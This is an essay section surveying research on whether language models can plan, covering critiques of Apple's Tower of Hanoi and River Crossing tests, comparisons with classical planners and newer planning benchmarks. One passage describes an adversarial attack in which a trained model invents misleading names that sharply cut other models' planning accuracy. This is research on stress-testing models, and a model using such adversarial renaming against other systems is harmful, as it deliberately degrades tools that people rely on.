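The best-known reply to Apple, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the models had failed because the answers were too long. A solution for n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen counted about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per move. Apple allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

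| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A complete answer for 13 or more disks therefore could not fit within the limit, so a model's failure to write one is not evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 from the revised paper. But the models had already failed at 8 or 9 disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the limit.

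An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, because Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and proposes instead that the models choose to stop early. As evidence, Lawsen cites answers in which a model writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop to avoid writing too much.

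Another possible explanation is that the models made occasional mistakes that added up over long solutions, but a constant error rate would produce a gentler decline than Apple found. According to Marcus, Claude solved somewhat under 80% of the puzzles with seven disks. The solution for eight disks is twice as long, so at the same error rate Claude should have solved roughly 60% of those, but it solved almost none. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after only 40 or 50 moves.

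Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its output turned off, and it still failed at eight disks. The result is inconclusive, because a model can still make mistakes without randomness. In Blocks World, R1 failed at four blocks without randomness but did not fail until 30 with it. A failure point that shifts this much with one setting is poor evidence of a fixed limit on reasoning.

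Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the output limit caused the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without progress. Because each answer was short, neither the output limit nor a tendency to avoid long answers can fully explain these results. However, a single mistake still made the whole attempt fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model planned poorly or lost track of the disks.

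### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of Apple's original River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three, and the models received zeros for failing to solve those puzzles. Lawsen adds that they were marked down for "correctly recognizing" this, but offers no evidence that they recognised it, and o1-preview had failed to identify most of the impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible.

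In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger ones need a bigger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they never plainly say that the original versions were unsolvable. They argue that their finding still holds because the models mostly failed at three pairs and above, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve. That is a fair reply, and because the solution is so short, these failures are better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi results. But in one printed transcript, Claude said that the rule about agents was unclear and then objected to a position that was allowed, so some of the failures may have begun with a misreading.

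Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, the capacity Apple had used for three pairs, so not all reasoning models failed there. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, which take about 200 moves.

The 100-pair result is not very impressive, because a boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their own agent. Gemini only had to find this method and repeat it. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three, which has few valid solutions and no such shortcut. Gemini used the most text on it and had its lowest success rate there. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the collapse Apple reported in the Tower of Hanoi, where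 each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, is weak evidence of how well models search for a plan.

### Should the models have had tools?

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, points out that ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and asks why anyone should judge the model without it.

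Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, not just get correct answers. They compare the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it. A model can write the Tower of Hanoi program from memory because it is a standard programming exercise, but they question whether a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. A model can sometimes do the second without the first, since GPT-4 wrote working planners for unfamiliar domains in 2023 but was bad at tracking the state of a few blocks.

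The exam comparison also counts against Apple's choice of puzzle. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach quotes the critic Sean Goedecke, who argues that these puzzles require following an algorithm, as a computer does, more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires. A mistake at move 45 matters to anyone who needs 255 correct moves, but it is weak evidence that a model cannot reason, as a slip would be for a programmer sorting a thousand numbers by hand.

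### Gary Marcus and the wider argument

Marcus did the most to bring these results to a wide audience. He had already used the o1 evaluation in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* as an example of performance dropping sharply as problems get bigger. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* he combined Apple's study with Kambhampati's work and his own argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data but fail on others. He concluded that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence.

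Marcus acknowledged a weakness in Apple's case: many people also fail with eight disks. He answered that machines should do better, since people invented computers to carry out long calculations without mistakes. That is a reasonable demand for a reliable machine, but it means that failing the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show a model can't reason, because people who can reason also fail it. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers on the Apple study, told Marcus that the case rested instead on the models' failure to use the supplied algorithm and on what their chains of thought looked like. Kambhampati's warning about reading too much into chains of thought applies to the second part of this evidence.

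Marcus answered other critics in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He correctly pointed out that an answer of 255 moves fits easily within the output limit. When critics suggested that bigger models might succeed, he replied that nobody could know in advance which model would be big enough for which problem. He counted the success with code as support for his long-standing view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

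He then dismissed Lawsen's comment as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes, Lawsen said he had meant the comment as satire and was alarmed to see it taken seriously. The comment still contained a correct objection, and Apple changed its River Crossing tests.

In the same post, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". Later results made that description outdated. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis said even very successful scientists might list on their CVs. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong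 Reasons?* (2026) recounts.

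## Language models match classical planners, 2025 to 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 matched LAMA, the planner that most earlier studies used for comparison. In 2026 they added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more problems than any planner they tested. Two of the three researchers helped write the strongest of those planners, Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

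### 360 new problems

The researchers generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. The new Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and LAMA's longest plan for them had 1,194 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

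| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, minding allergies) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern on a floor) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (take lift passengers to their floors) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
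| Rovers (collect samples and images on a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes around a grid) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, then tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

A third planner, DecStar, solved 227. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so nearly all of the progress came with reasoning models. The plans were also much longer than before. In 2024 o1-preview had seldom managed more than 28 steps, whereas several of the new plans had over 200, and GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. (The 477 blocks are the size of the largest problem in the set, not of the largest one that a model solved.)

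Gemini's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is too small to mean much. Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, and since random names can hardly make a problem easier, differences of that size are probably due to chance. It is fair to call Gemini level with the best planners.

### What the random names changed

Renaming everything reduced the number of problems GPT-5 solved by about a quarter, from 205 to 152. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93 and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. It came close to meeting the standard that Kambhampati's group had set with Mystery Blocksworld, and did so on far harder problems.

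Even with random names, a domain's structure can still reveal which domain it is. For example, a grid on which one thing pushes another is recognisably Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues therefore read Gemini's chains of thought for signs that it had identified the domain. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised, falling from 104 to 97, and seven fewer in the others, falling from 141 to 134. If its success depended on recalling familiar domains, it should have lost more in the ones it did not recognise. This suggests that recall doesn't account for the whole result, though the check isn't conclusive, since a model might draw on a familiar pattern without naming it. Recognising a domain also gave Gemini at most a method, which it still had to apply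 to a new problem without an illegal step.

### Was the comparison fair to the planners?

Each planner ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The planners typically finished within seconds, and the models used orders of magnitude more energy. A planner is still the better first choice for anyone who already has a PDDL file.

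The difference in knowledge matters more for judging reasoning. A general planner gets only the rules of Blocksworld, so it has to search. Gemini often avoided searching by unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding, which takes at most four actions per block. A short program written for Blocksworld could solve all 45 problems this way, so Gemini's 34 to 29 win over Scorpion Maidu in this domain isn't evidence that it searches better.

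Spanner is a more interesting case because Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks under random names without ever recognising the domain. An agent that walks past a spanner cannot go back for it. LAMA's distance estimates do not account for this, because they treat the agent as still being everywhere it has been, which is probably why LAMA solved only 15. The tasks are easy for a solver that notices from the rules that the agent cannot go back, and noticing such things is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

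The planners did better in domains with fewer shortcuts to find or more to keep track of. In Sokoban, a careless push can make the goal unreachable, and no simple recipe avoids this, so search helps. In Miconic, almost any order of pick-ups works, and all three planners solved every problem. Gemini's nine failures there probably came from mistakes in very long plans. The planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than Gemini's 245.

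### Shortest plans

Any valid plan counted in that comparison. Optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan, is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a result that seems to contradict this. On large Blocksworld problems, Gemini 3 Pro often produced a shortest plan where the planners produced no plan.

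They built most of the problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. No two blocks needed for the goal tower start in the same stack. Moving each block that covers one of them to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block except the lowest:

shortest length = 2 × (covering blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In the simplest problem of one series, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps. In a harder series, each stack contains two goal blocks, and the solver has to go back and forth between stacks.

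| Series | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest possible | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and more stacks, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Taller and taller stacks, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Stacks, height and goal blocks all grow | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Two interleaved goal blocks in each stack | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini solved 61 of the 174 problems, 43 of them with a shortest plan. A planner that guarantees shortest plans failed on practically everything.

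The planners had only 60 seconds per problem, though, compared with 30 minutes in the other study. In the third series, LAMA first failed at 26 stacks, which contain roughly 450 blocks and so allow about 400,000 stacking and unstacking actions. LAMA lists the possible actions before it starts searching, which may have used up much of the minute. The problems in the first three series also split into easy subproblems. Clearing each goal block and then stacking them in order is always optimal, so a solver that uses this method never has to compare alternatives. When the goal blocks were interleaved, the method was no longer optimal, and most of Gemini's valid plans were noticeably longer than necessary. LAMA found shorter plans than Gemini for two of the smaller problems in that series.

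The result shows a model finding the structure of a problem and then following it accurately for hundreds of steps, though it doesn't overturn the planners' advantage in optimal planning generally. Gemini's chain of thought grew steadily, by about 47 tokens per step of the plan, as one would expect if it was working through the stacks one block at a time.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as operations on a graph, with "detach node" and "attach node" in place of unstacking and stacking. This is close to the readable disguise that Egg Syntax had asked for. Gemini solved 14 of the 33 problems in the third series this way, including some large ones that it had failed in the original blocks wording, compared with 16 in that wording. The disguise made little difference when the new vocabulary was coherent and described the rules accurately.

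### Names chosen to make models fail

A less friendly vocabulary can still do a great deal of damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. It earned a reward mainly when a DeepSeek model, given the renamed problem, produced a plan that missed the goal. The researchers then tried the names on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025:

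| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to a given object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Scores fell most on the very simple key-and-door task, by more than 80% of their original value. However, the training procedure searched for the worst possible names, so these scores are a worst case. Nobody has measured how well people do with the same names.

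In a follow-up test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the invented names meant. It recovered most of the meanings and then planned well using its own translation. Like GPT-4 when given a key to the Mystery names, DeepSeek-R1 could translate and plan but didn't reliably combine the two skills.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied the internal representations of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, as it solved Blocksworld under 15 sets of names. Its representations of the same action under different names grew more alike as it reasoned, and inserting the later representations at an early stage raised its accuracy. The model evidently built up a meaning for each word from the rules. Its scores still ranged from 5% to 47%, and it did worst with names that formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and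 harvesting. Random strings were easy because QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld and translated it back. Misleading words may therefore be a stricter test than the random strings that Gemini 3.1 Pro handled well.

Scores also depend on how many tokens a model can use to reason. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40% as the researchers replaced more of the names. But they capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 to solve a disguised problem.

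### Are these only toy problems?

Blocksworld has four actions, no uncertainty and no user preferences to satisfy. Critics cited these simplifications to play down language models' failures in 2023, but they are an equally good reason to play down the successes of 2026. Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to get closer to everyday planning.

TravelPlanner requires an itinerary of several days, with transport, meals, lodging and sights, that fits a budget and the traveller's wishes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored under 1% on it and o1-preview about 10%, and travel planning remains difficult on newer benchmarks. In *TREK* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced a fully acceptable plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. About 86% of its plans could physically be carried out, but only about half met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs. It mainly struggled to satisfy the traveller, which Blocksworld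 doesn't test. *TravelEval* (2026) found GPT-5 only marginally better than the much older GPT-4o on some measures.

NATURAL PLAN, from Google, has three kinds of task: finding a time for a meeting, arranging to see friends around a city, and ordering a trip between cities that have direct flights. In 2024 GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved about a third of the trips. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a paper they revised in 2026, tested newer models on NATURAL PLAN and PlanBench. They ran each model alone and also in a system where it writes a PDDL file for a planner to solve:

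| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% |
| PlanBench: Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% |
| PlanBench: Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% |
| PlanBench: Logistics, disguised | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| NATURAL PLAN: calendar | 83% | 85% | 93% |
| NATURAL PLAN: meetings | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| NATURAL PLAN: trips | 5% | 3% | 98% |

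Gemini 3 Flash solves nearly all of PlanBench, including the Mystery problems that GPT-4 failed. GPT-5.4 scored low on four PlanBench tasks, even though the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on them, most likely because GPT-5.4 answered with little or no hidden reasoning. If so, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash is due more to settings than to differences between the two companies' models.

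The 5% on trips has another cause. If a traveller flies from Rome to Paris on the third day, NATURAL PLAN's answer key counts that day for both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for Rome. An itinerary that makes sense on that reading gets no marks. Adding a planner didn't help, presumably because it correctly solved the misread problem. Some of the calendar problems also have several correct answers, but the key lists only one.

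The marking adds further noise. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference solution, and when it marked the same set of answers three times, GPT-5.4's score on a task moved by about 7 points on average and by 12 at most. VAL would give the same result every time. The best defence of toy domains is that a wrong answer in Blocksworld is definitely wrong. More realistic tasks can reveal failures that Blocksworld can't, but they make it harder to tell whether the model or the marking was at fault.

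### Planning while acting

Real agents can also act, look at the result and adjust. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared this approach with writing a whole plan in advance. The 50 tasks included Blocksworld and two new domains, one about hospital beds and one about computer servers. The best model solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a full plan but only 40% when it acted step by step, where one illegal action ended the attempt.

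Acting should not have been harder, because an agent could have read the task, made a complete plan and then carried it out. Instead, the agents mostly committed to one action at a time. They checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to look when unsure. They also pressed on with impossible tasks, recognising fewer than one in ten across both ways of working.

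The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All are old, and the researchers deliberately chose models without long hidden reasoning, so the 40% can't be used to judge current agents. Recognising impossible tasks may be a separate skill that improves more slowly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning did better at checking single actions, but hardly better at judging whether a goal could be reached. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, correctly turned down 97% of the impossible trips in *TREK*.

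Newer models have been tested on broader agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 77%, on *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for planning agents on mobile phones. The model scored 93% on using ready-made skills but only 54% on working with sub-agents, where Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 69%.
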